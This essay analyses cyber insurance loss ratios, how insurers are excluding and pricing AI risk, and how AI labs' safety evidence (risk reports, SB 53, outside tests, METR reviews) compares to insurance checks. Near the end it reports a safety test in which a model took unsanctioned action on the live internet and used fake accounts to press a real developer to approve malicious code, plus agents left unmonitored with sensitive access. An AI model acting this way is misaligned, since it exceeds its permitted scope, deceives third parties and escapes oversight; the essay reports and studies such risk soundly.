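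At-Bay's own claims data account for only part of the rise in the loss ratio from 55.8 to 73 per cent. Its claims became 7 per cent more frequent and 2 per cent more expensive in 2025, which alone would have raised the ratio to about 61 per cent. A price cut of about 17 per cent would account for the rest. New estimates of old claims might also account for it, because a year's ratio usually includes corrections to the amounts set aside for earlier years' claims. At-Bay raised its estimate of the average 2024 claim by 30 per cent. If its accounts had used the earlier estimate, correcting it would have added nearly 17 points to the 2025 ratio. Insurers normally set money aside for such increases, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

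At-Bay's growth makes its loss ratio harder to interpret. The company rose from 32nd to 7th place in one year, with $281 million of premiums in 2024. Some of that jump may come from policies that it had previously sold for other insurers and now carried itself. An insurer that grows this fast has many recent policies that may still lead to lawsuits, so its early loss ratios depend heavily on estimates.

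At-Bay doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the ratio. Its *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) comes closest to an explanation, in a passage about class actions that arrive long after an attack. Such lawsuits would fit an increase in the cost of claims from earlier years. AM Best has reaffirmed the rating of At-Bay's insurance company, but that rating measures the company's ability to pay claims, not the value of its scans.

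Beazley's low ratios are no better evidence for other methods. The American Academy of Actuaries notes that Beazley reported a cyber loss ratio of 48.5 per cent for the first half of 2025, three times its 16 per cent ratio in the American figures for the full year. The two figures cover different business and may use different accounting. Beazley also moved a block of policies from an offshore company to an American one in 2025, which tripled its reported premiums to $571 million. That transfer explains the American market's apparent growth and made the market's loss ratio look better. Without Beazley in either year, the market's ratio rose from about 50 to 56 per cent.

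Coalition, another insurer that relies on scans, is not among the 20 largest groups. It sells policies as a managing general agent (MGA) for other insurers, and those policies count towards the other insurers' results, so the regulators' tables give no clean loss ratio for Coalition. The company publishes claim frequency instead. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) shows that its claim frequency fell by 7 per cent in 2024, while the number of claims across the American market rose by almost 40 per cent. The company also advertises that its policyholders have 73 per cent fewer claims than the industry average.

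Coalition (2025) based that comparison on 2023 data, dividing the industry's stand-alone claims by its stand-alone policies. Coalition's later figures imply that its own frequency in 2023 was about 1.6 per cent, so the industry average must have been about 6 per cent. That is close to the 5.72 per cent Coalition reports for its customers with revenue above $100 million. Much of the difference could therefore come from Coalition's smaller customers. The industry figure also includes excess policies, and one attack on a large company can produce a claim under each of them.

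The ratios therefore do not show whether technical checking worked. They are consistent with no benefit, or with a modest one that insurers passed on to customers through lower prices. A very large benefit is less likely, because claims per policy did not clearly fall after 2021 and the scan-based insurer with a published ratio did worse than the market.

### A better test of checking

An insurer would have to compare claim costs per customer, rather than loss ratios, to isolate the effect of checking. Suppose checked customers each pay $10,000 in premiums and cost $6,000 in claims, while unchecked customers each pay $15,000 and cost $9,000. Both groups have a loss ratio of 60 per cent, even though the checked customers' claims cost a third less.

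The two groups would also need companies of similar size and industry, with the same limits and retentions. An insurer could arrange this by scanning every applicant but showing the underwriter the results for only a randomly chosen half. It would then wait at least three years, to allow time for lawsuits, before comparing the cost of claims per $1 million of cover in the two halves. No insurer appears to have published such a trial.

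A lower cost in one half would show that the scan helped the insurer choose customers or set conditions, but not that the companies had become safer, because underwriters who see bad scans may refuse more applicants. To find out whether they had, the insurer would also have to learn what happened to the companies it refused.

A simpler improvement would be for insurers to publish loss ratios at constant prices, grouped by the year in which each policy began. If At-Bay's prices had fallen by 20 per cent, for example, its 2025 loss ratio of 73 per cent would be 58 per cent at the old prices. Most insurers already make this calculation when they set premiums. If they published the results, outsiders could see whether a higher loss ratio came from riskier customers or lower prices, though outsiders would still need to allow for changes in cover.

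### Whether competition is loosening the checks

After 2000, competition first lowered prices and then shortened the forms. Prices are falling again. AM Best found that the steepest cuts came in the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, but S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, from summer 2026, describes the American decline as slowing. Both may be right, since AM Best's figures end in March. Snape's *Cyber rates keep falling* (2026) reported in September that prices were still going down but that buyers had to work harder for reductions. In Britain, companies with revenue of £1 billion to £5 billion got cuts of 19 per cent.

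Cyber cover is widening in some ways and narrowing in others. S&P Global Ratings reports that competition has led some insurers to cover more of the income policyholders lose when a supplier is attacked. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Soft Market Trap in Cyber*, an opinion piece, argues that insurers are adding cover for pollution and bodily injury without assessing those risks or charging for them. But Snape (2026) warns in *Cyber’s soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* that low prices can hide exclusions and sublimits that matter to companies dependent on outside technology. A policy can therefore cover more kinds of loss than before but still pay little for the most likely ones.

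There is less evidence that insurers have relaxed their security requirements. When the market first began to soften, the broker WTW saw some clients allowed to skip questions, and even the additional ransomware form (Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers race to cyber*). The same article suggests that insurers were most flexible with clients whose security was strong, so skipping a form may have been a reward for security those clients had already demonstrated. S&P Global Ratings still credits insurers with enforcing robust requirements. Insurance Business' *Cyber premiums fall, but fears of underpricing loom* quotes a complaint that technical questions have become too detailed, especially for small companies that outsource their IT.

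Scans may survive a soft market better than the audits of 2000 did, because they cost the insurer little and the applicant nothing. Competition is more likely to weaken the checks that customers notice, such as proof that MFA covers every account, or a refusal to insure a company until it has tested its backups. Outsiders would struggle to see this, because an insurer can keep a long form and a daily scan while it accepts applicants it would have turned away in 2021. Neither the regulators' figures nor the insurers' own reports include the share of applicants that fail a check and get cover anyway.

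## How insurers are pricing deployed AI systems

When a company's AI system gives a customer false advice or rejects a job applicant unfairly, the company usually turns to insurance it bought for other purposes. Few business policies mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced, a problem insurers call silent cover. They faced the same problem around 2000, when companies claimed for hacking losses under general liability policies. Insurers are now responding as they did then, by excluding the new losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cover for them.

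### Exclusions, express cover and silence

In September 2026 RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson. Romanosky had also led the earlier study of cyber insurance filings. According to Hinton's summary, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group does neither. Romanosky and Robinson found the exclusions in filings with state regulators but inferred that last group by elimination, so its size is uncertain. An insurer can also exclude AI losses from one type of policy and cover them in another.

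Most of the exclusions use wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes an optional ISO form, available since January 2026, that removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated camera system that passes thousands of defective parts on a production line. It is unclear whether a "pass" counts as a response, and a court may have to decide.

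The insurer W.R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could remove the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG has said it has no plans to use its own, and *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) notes that other insurers have not put theirs into effect either. ISO's forms appear in more than 80 per cent of American property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on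 how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions. It is therefore too early to say that most companies have lost cover, as Hinton (2026) does in the headline *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*.

CSIS also reproduces a table, adapted from work by Aon, that matches 14 AI risks against eight types of corporate insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates how far insurers have pulled back from covering AI, because many of the combinations probably pair a loss with a type of policy that never covered that kind of loss.

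If a policy doesn't mention AI, the policyholder may be paid for an AI-related loss, but there is a good chance of a dispute because the wording may have been written without AI in mind. For example, some cyber policies cover the acts of a "user". CSIS warns that if the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that misuses its access. Brokers also dislike broad exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by selling cover, but policyholders have the same complaint.

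### Losses under other names

Silent cover also hides AI losses from the insurers who pay for them. In Allianz's annual survey, businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet AI is not among the 20 largest causes in insurance claims data. Allianz explained in November that claims staff record most AI losses as cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' claims (claims against a company's managers), and that most insurers have no way to mark a claim as AI-related (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

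Allianz proposes to sort these losses by cause:

| Type of loss | Example from Allianz |
|---|---|
| The AI system makes a harmful mistake | A driver-assistance system allegedly missed a vehicle in a truck's blind spot |
| A legal or management failure involving AI | Investors sue a company for exaggerating its use of AI |
| Criminals use AI to do more damage | A deepfake video call led an employee of the engineering firm Arup to send £20 million to fraudsters |
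| Dependence on AI makes another event worse | An outage at a retailer disabled AI stock planning, and warehouses went back to paper |

Allianz estimates that either the truck crash or a single lawsuit over exaggerated claims about AI could cost the industry about $100 million. An insurer could easily record the retailer's loss as an ordinary outage, but Allianz thinks dependence on AI contributed more to the cost than the outage did. Allianz sells insurance for these risks, and its statement that known losses are "just the tip of the iceberg" is a guess about claims that nobody has labelled as AI-related.

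Public records are a poor substitute for claims data. Of 713 generative AI incidents that RAND examined in one database, 84 per cent involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits in another, 60 per cent concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. An insurer can learn little from either database about a hospital or bank that uses another company's model. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that such companies barely appear in the data. The totals also depend heavily on the source. Wolfe Research, cited by CSIS, estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025 alone.

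### Policies, limits and prices

The insurers that do cover AI expressly offer quite different things.

| Insurer | What the cover pays for | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performs worse than an agreed level | Insurer and client agree on the measure in advance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million; continuing checks of the model's quality |
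| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million; certification against the AIUC-1 standard |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For midsize and large companies |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, misuse of data rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies with their own generative AI models |
| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes | An addition to its cyber policy |

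Armilla is a managing general agent, so the insurers Chaucer and Axis back its policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a San Francisco start-up. AXA XL's cover excludes companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT, a group that probably includes most businesses that want AI insurance.

Businesses that deploy an AI model can recover little from the company that built it. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $100,000 a year with OpenAI could recover at most 2 per cent of a $5 million loss. The main exception is intellectual property, where large developers promise to protect customers against claims.

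AI developers cannot buy enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic's IPO filing also warns investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

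Prices are harder to find than limits. RAND found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the regulated market, so the public can't read the premium formulas as it can for cyber insurance. The closest evidence is a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, in which more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent extra for explicit generative AI cover. On a $10,000 policy, 10 per cent is $1,000, which would not pay for much testing.

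### What buyers have to show

Buyers of ordinary policies often have to show nothing. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and concluded that insurers collected little data on clients' use of AI. Some insurers have since added questions; Beazley, for example, asks about AI governance as a condition of cover. The answers are self-reported and have all the weaknesses of the early cyber forms. A company can truthfully say it has a policy on AI use while its staff paste customer records into a public chatbot.

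Munich Re's product, on sale since 2018, relies on technical attestation. Suppose a lender uses an AI tool to read 200,000 loan documents a year, and the policy pays $50 for each error above an agreed rate of 1 per cent. If the tool gets 1.4 per cent wrong, it makes 800 extra errors and the insurer pays $40,000. To set the rate, the insurer can run the tool on documents whose correct readings it already knows. Ten errors in 1,000 documents would be consistent with a true error rate of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. A hundred errors in 10,000 would narrow the range to about 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

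An insurer can estimate how often an AI system makes errors by testing it on many cases. A cyber insurer has to wait for claims, because it cannot attack a client 10,000 times to see how often criminals would succeed. But testing requires a task with right answers and many cases. It would work much less well for an AI agent that negotiates contracts, where people may disagree about what counts as an error and one bad contract could cost more than thousands of misread forms.

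AIUC requires agents to be certified against AIUC-1, a standard for their safety and reliability. CSIS reports that outside evaluators test certified systems every quarter, whereas renewal forms are yearly. ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, became a named policyholder in February 2026. AIUC does not appear to have published claims data showing that certified systems cause fewer losses, and with so few policyholders it is too soon to expect any. The certificate may still help ElevenLabs win customers, as NCSA's audit did for websites in 1997.

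### Where the cyber record is a poor guide

The controls that cyber insurers spent years identifying seem to help with few AI incidents. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk, told Hinton that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. If those incidents resemble the ones in public databases, most were deepfakes and misinformation, which backups and MFA are not designed to stop. The figure might be lower for incidents that lead to insurance claims.

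The cost of a typical claim is also unclear. CSIS lists losses ranging from C$812, for a false promise by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's settlement, and attributes them all to AI systems that confidently produce false content. But Anthropic's case concerned pirated books, and Arup, also on the list, lost its money to criminals. An insurer that separated these causes, as Allianz plans to, would find a narrower range of losses within each.

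A test result also applies only to the version tested. A company's own staff make the changes to its network, but a supplier can update an AI model without its customers doing anything. If the supplier replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, customers will use an untested version until the next test, almost three months later. An insurer could require a new test after every major update as a condition of cover, though small clients may not know when the model has been updated.

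Tests can be harsher or easier than ordinary use. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. No insurer should price an office assistant as if it had an 8 per cent chance of taking such action, because safety tests often give models unusual tasks and tools. But a customer service system may pass every scripted test and fail when real customers write in another language or try to trick it. The lender's error rate is useful only if the test documents are as messy as the real ones.

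AI insurers have some advantages over cyber insurers. AI losses can result from accidents, not only from attackers who adapt when a company improves its defences. Companies may also find it easier to share reports of AI mistakes. Criminals can use a report of an unpatched software flaw to decide where to attack, but CSIS notes that they learn nothing comparable from a report that an AI system approved a false invoice. A report explaining how somebody tricked the system is riskier to share, since others could copy the method.

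### A thousand clients and one model

The largest difference may be how many clients can fail together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $250,000 loss from AI. If the failures are independent:

average claims = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3

In most years the insurer receives between 7 and 13 claims, and it receives more than 20 in only about one year in 670. Now suppose all the clients use the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing for everyone. The average is still 10 claims a year, but in any given year the insurer receives either none or 1,000.

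An insurer must have money available for the bad year, and the investors who supply it want a return. The table uses an assumed return of 8 per cent and leaves out staff costs, commissions and profit. In the table's third case, the clients are divided equally among four models that fail independently.

| | Independent failures | One shared model | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
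| Bad year | 20 claims | 1,000 claims | 250 claims |
| Money set aside | $5 million | $250 million | $62.5 million |
| Average claims cost | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Return to investors | $0.4 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Premium per client | $2,900 | $22,500 | $7,500 |

When clients all share one model, each pays almost eight times as much for the same expected loss. Few would accept that price, which helps explain why insurers prefer low limits and exclusions. An insurer that ignored the shared model and charged $2,900 would probably look very successful for a while. It would have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, in which case its loss ratio would be zero throughout.

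Real failures would be less extreme, because a fault in a model would harm only some clients. If it hurt one client in ten, the bad year would bring 100 claims. Even so, an insurer that knew which model each client used could limit how many depend on any one model, and the four-model column shows how much that could save. Asking clients which model they use takes almost no effort, but they may not know, because the model may be inside software they bought from someone else.

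Companies that use different models can also suffer losses at the same time. RAND warns of attacks that exploit the same weakness in many AI systems, and of court rulings that suddenly make a common practice unlawful. After such a ruling, many companies could be sued over something they had done for years, whichever model they used.

Cyber losses can spread further than CSIS suggests. It contrasts AI risk with cyber insurance, where it says the design of each organisation's own systems limits how far losses can spread. But it also mentions the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty product disrupted companies around the world. Cyber insurers have worried for years about a failure at a major cloud provider. They have not solved the problem of one failure causing losses at many companies, and AI may make it worse.

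### The case against relying on insurers

Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Josephine Wolff, whose history of cyber insurance was discussed earlier, expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they argue that insurers will price cover mainly on a company's size and industry because loss data are scarce and soon out of date. Judging the safety of an AI system also takes expertise that most insurers lack, and an insurer that pays for it may lose business to one that doesn't. Pricing on size and industry can keep an insurer solvent, but it gives a company no reason to make its system safer.

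Suppose two companies each handle a million customer conversations a year with similar AI systems. Each has an expected loss of $12,000 and, at a 60 per cent loss ratio, pays a $20,000 premium. One could halve its expected loss by spending $8,000 on testing. If the insurer took the lower expected loss into account, the premium would fall by $10,000, which is more than the testing cost. The premium would stay the same if the insurer based it only on the number of conversations, and the insured company would have little reason to spend the money.

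Schwarcz and Wolff say that fear of lawsuits may again keep insurers from recording incidents in detail. They also expect insurers to exclude or cap the largest AI risks, as cyber insurers did with theirs. They accept that performance guarantees for models can work in narrow fields with a long record. For everything else, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests before harm occurs.

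Their account of cyber pricing is slightly too pessimistic, since more than half of the premium formulas in the earlier filings included security, though underwriters gave it only modest weight.

*AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, makes the harsher prediction that no customer will ever see a payout. The cyber record does not support this, since American insurers paid on almost 10,000 cyber claims in 2024, though they closed others without payment.

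### The case for insurance

The fullest reply comes from Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works at AIUC. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout argues that the lack of past losses matters less than it seems, because insurers can test AI systems cheaply by red-teaming them (trying to make them misbehave). Trout also defends crude pricing, arguing that even a premium based on volume discourages reckless expansion, since a company that doubles its number of conversations pays twice as much. The premium in the example above does have that effect, but it discourages the careful company's expansion just as much.

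Trout says cyber insurers have started to overcome their lack of information through continuous scans, data from cloud companies and agreement on controls such as MFA. Insurers certainly have more information than they did in 2015, but the evidence that this made their customers safer is much weaker.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that because insurance normally makes companies less careful, it can reduce harm overall only if they were already taking too little care for some other reason and the insurer prevents more carelessness than the insurance causes. Trout thinks the leading AI developers qualify because they are racing for market share, their rivals benefit from any safety research they publish, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them before they had paid all their victims.

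Trout sees much less potential for insurance against small losses and faulty products, because customers already punish a company whose product doesn't work. Yet AI insurers now mostly cover these risks. The argument for insurance is strongest for catastrophes, which insurers are unwilling to cover. Trout proposes a mutual, an insurer that the AI developers would own together and that would inspect them all. If they won't form one, governments could require them to carry catastrophe cover.

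The precedent for pricing AI risk is nuclear power. Trout reports that insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 per reactor each year, which proved roughly right, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can price a danger with little history when their own money is at stake. But a reactor changes little for decades and government inspectors visit it, whereas an AI developer may release several new models in one policy year.

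In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist address companies that sell AI products. They argue that large customers want proof that a product is safe, so a small AI company buys insurance to win them, and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance. Trout also took a job there, but Trout's academic research predates it and received no money from the company. The mechanism they describe is plausible, and cyber insurance offers some support for it, since many companies bought security products to qualify for cover. But it rewards companies for meeting whatever requirements the insurer sets, so it makes products safer only to the extent that those requirements do.

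The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, has published both Trout's article and an opposing one by Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Some of its own researchers are closer to Trout's view. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, written with staff of the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) argue that premiums tied to safety standards can reward careful companies.

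AI insurers could settle part of this dispute by publishing how much a client's premium falls when its test results improve. If the premium barely falls, Schwarcz and Wolff are right about pricing, no matter how many tests the insurer requires.

### Licensed verifiers

CSIS accepts much of the criticism of cyber insurance but concludes that AI insurance needs better information than cyber insurers had. It proposes a national database of AI incidents and a group of federal and state officials to review exclusions before they become standard. It also wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against measurable standards. The non-profit Fathom developed this idea and paid for the CSIS paper.

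Connecticut has already adopted a version. From July 2027 the state may license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot, and courts will give their findings a defined weight as evidence. An Ohio bill would go further by presuming that a company with a verified system is not liable. A plaintiff could overcome that presumption only with strong evidence of deliberate misconduct, deception or concealment.

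Gabriel Weil, who favours insurance, objects that AI developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Banks similarly shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and that both states' plans forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check. These rules remove one conflict of interest but leave verifiers, like SOC 2 auditors, dependent on their clients. The insurer or the state could choose the verifier instead.

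The Ohio bill would also make claims harder to learn from. Verified companies would lose fewer lawsuits because of the presumption, so their insurers would pay less even if their systems harmed just as many people. An insurer comparing verified with unverified clients might then conclude that verification had made AI safer.

### A public backstop

CSIS's last proposal is for Congress to plan for losses too large for insurers to cover. The model is nuclear power, where each operator carries its own insurance, the industry pays for a second layer, and the government provides a backstop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC with co-authors from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It argues that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

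The government's share could still be large. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites the same report's estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage. If the industry pool held $20 billion, private money would cover about a fifth of that and taxpayers would pay the rest.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about whether AI can be insured to prove exaggerated. They point out that policies that don't mention AI already cover liability for it, and predict that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They value the US cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion, although it appears from regulators' figures to have been little more than $9 billion in 2025, including foreign insurers. Their prediction is reasonable for ordinary losses. But cyber insurance grew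 while insurers excluded or capped its worst catastrophes, so its growth is weak evidence that they will cover an AI failure that affects thousands of clients at once.

CSIS answers that if the optimists are right, the backstop will cost nothing because it will never pay out. But a developer that expects the government to pay for the worst outcomes has less reason to prevent them. Ten years without such an outcome also would not show that the optimists were right, because that would be likely even if the yearly risk were 1 per cent.

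A cheaper first step would be to make insurers estimate such losses before any occur. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. To produce an estimate, each insurer would have to work out how many of its clients depend on the same model, including those whose policies don't mention AI.

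## What the record implies for AI labs' safety evidence

Anyone who prices catastrophic AI risk, or writes rules to limit it, depends on evidence from the labs that build the most capable models. Labs know far more about their models than outsiders do, just as applicants for cyber cover know more about their own computers than insurers do. They publish test results in the system cards that accompany new models, and some also publish risk reports, which assess how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders test the models too, and a few now work inside the labs.

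This evidence falls into roughly the same order as the evidence that cyber insurers use.

| Cyber insurance | AI labs | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | System cards and risk reports | Whether the argument holds together and fits the lab's earlier reports |
| Signed attestation | Safety frameworks and other statements covered by laws such as California's SB 53 | What the lab has promised, and in which document |
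| Outside scan | Tests by a government institute or independent evaluator | How the model behaved on tasks that the lab did not choose |
| Inside data and hands-on examination | Reviews by outsiders who can see internal records and question staff | Whether the reviewer thinks the lab's account matches its records |

### Risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

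The reports have since become much more detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. A reader can see which claims the conclusion depends on, but has to trust Anthropic for most of the observations behind them.

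Comparing successive reports is one of the few checks open to everyone. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other admissions, including a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Few applicants for cyber insurance volunteer such lapses. These admissions make the rest of Anthropic's report more credible, but they don't show how many lapses it has yet to find.

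A lab can also be right about a risk and still present poor evidence for its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and one missing answer had been counted as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a major field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

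### Statements with legal force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, brings some of these publications closer to signed attestations. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, or about whether a large developer follows its framework.

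The threat is weaker than rescission in two ways. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, whereas Cottage Health could have lost its cover over an honest mistake. The act also caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity and investor lawsuits may therefore deter a lab more than the penalty does.

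A developer can also reduce its legal exposure by promising less. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it complies with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The new framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic for a separate compliance framework that he says has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

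Amodei has a point, since a fixed security promise can go out of date, as Cottage's lawyers might have argued. But a reader now has to know which document contains a promise before relying on it. Trout notes that critics of insurance have found insurers encouraging clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Labs' lawyers could respond to a disclosure law by encouraging labs to do the same.

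### Tests by outsiders

An outside tester chooses the tasks, so the lab cannot leave out the awkward ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

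If these were among the institute's 122 runs with OpenAI and Anthropic models, 10 of which went wrong, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21 per cent of its runs and the other models in about 1 per cent. The combined rate of 8 per cent is therefore a poor estimate both for Mythos 5 and for the other models.

AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general releases. The result is therefore mainly evidence of what Mythos 5 might do under weak controls. Outside tests also reveal little about what happens inside the lab, where the newest models are in use for months before anyone else has access.

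### Reviewers inside the lab

METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot with access to an unredacted draft, and has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times since. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave their best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

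An insurer would treat evidence that a model is too weak to do much damage differently from evidence that its safeguards work. A small company with poor security may be a good risk this year because it has little to steal, but it stops being one as it grows. Evidence that a model is weak likewise loses its value when the lab trains a stronger one.

The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples omitted from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

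*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a second, much deeper METR project. METR spent eleven weeks studying internal training data and scores for unreleased models, and questioning Anthropic's researchers. It neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

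The public sentence was consistent with the private one, but it left readers more certain than Anthropic was. METR's estimate was also about two, and most of the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

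Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to identify which findings depended on redacted material, but readers still had to rely on its judgement. When a reviewer has inside access, readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the lab, which is an improvement if the reviewer is competent and has less to gain than the lab from a favourable verdict.

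Outside evaluators' access has since widened. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and have them report incidents.

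### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring labs to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

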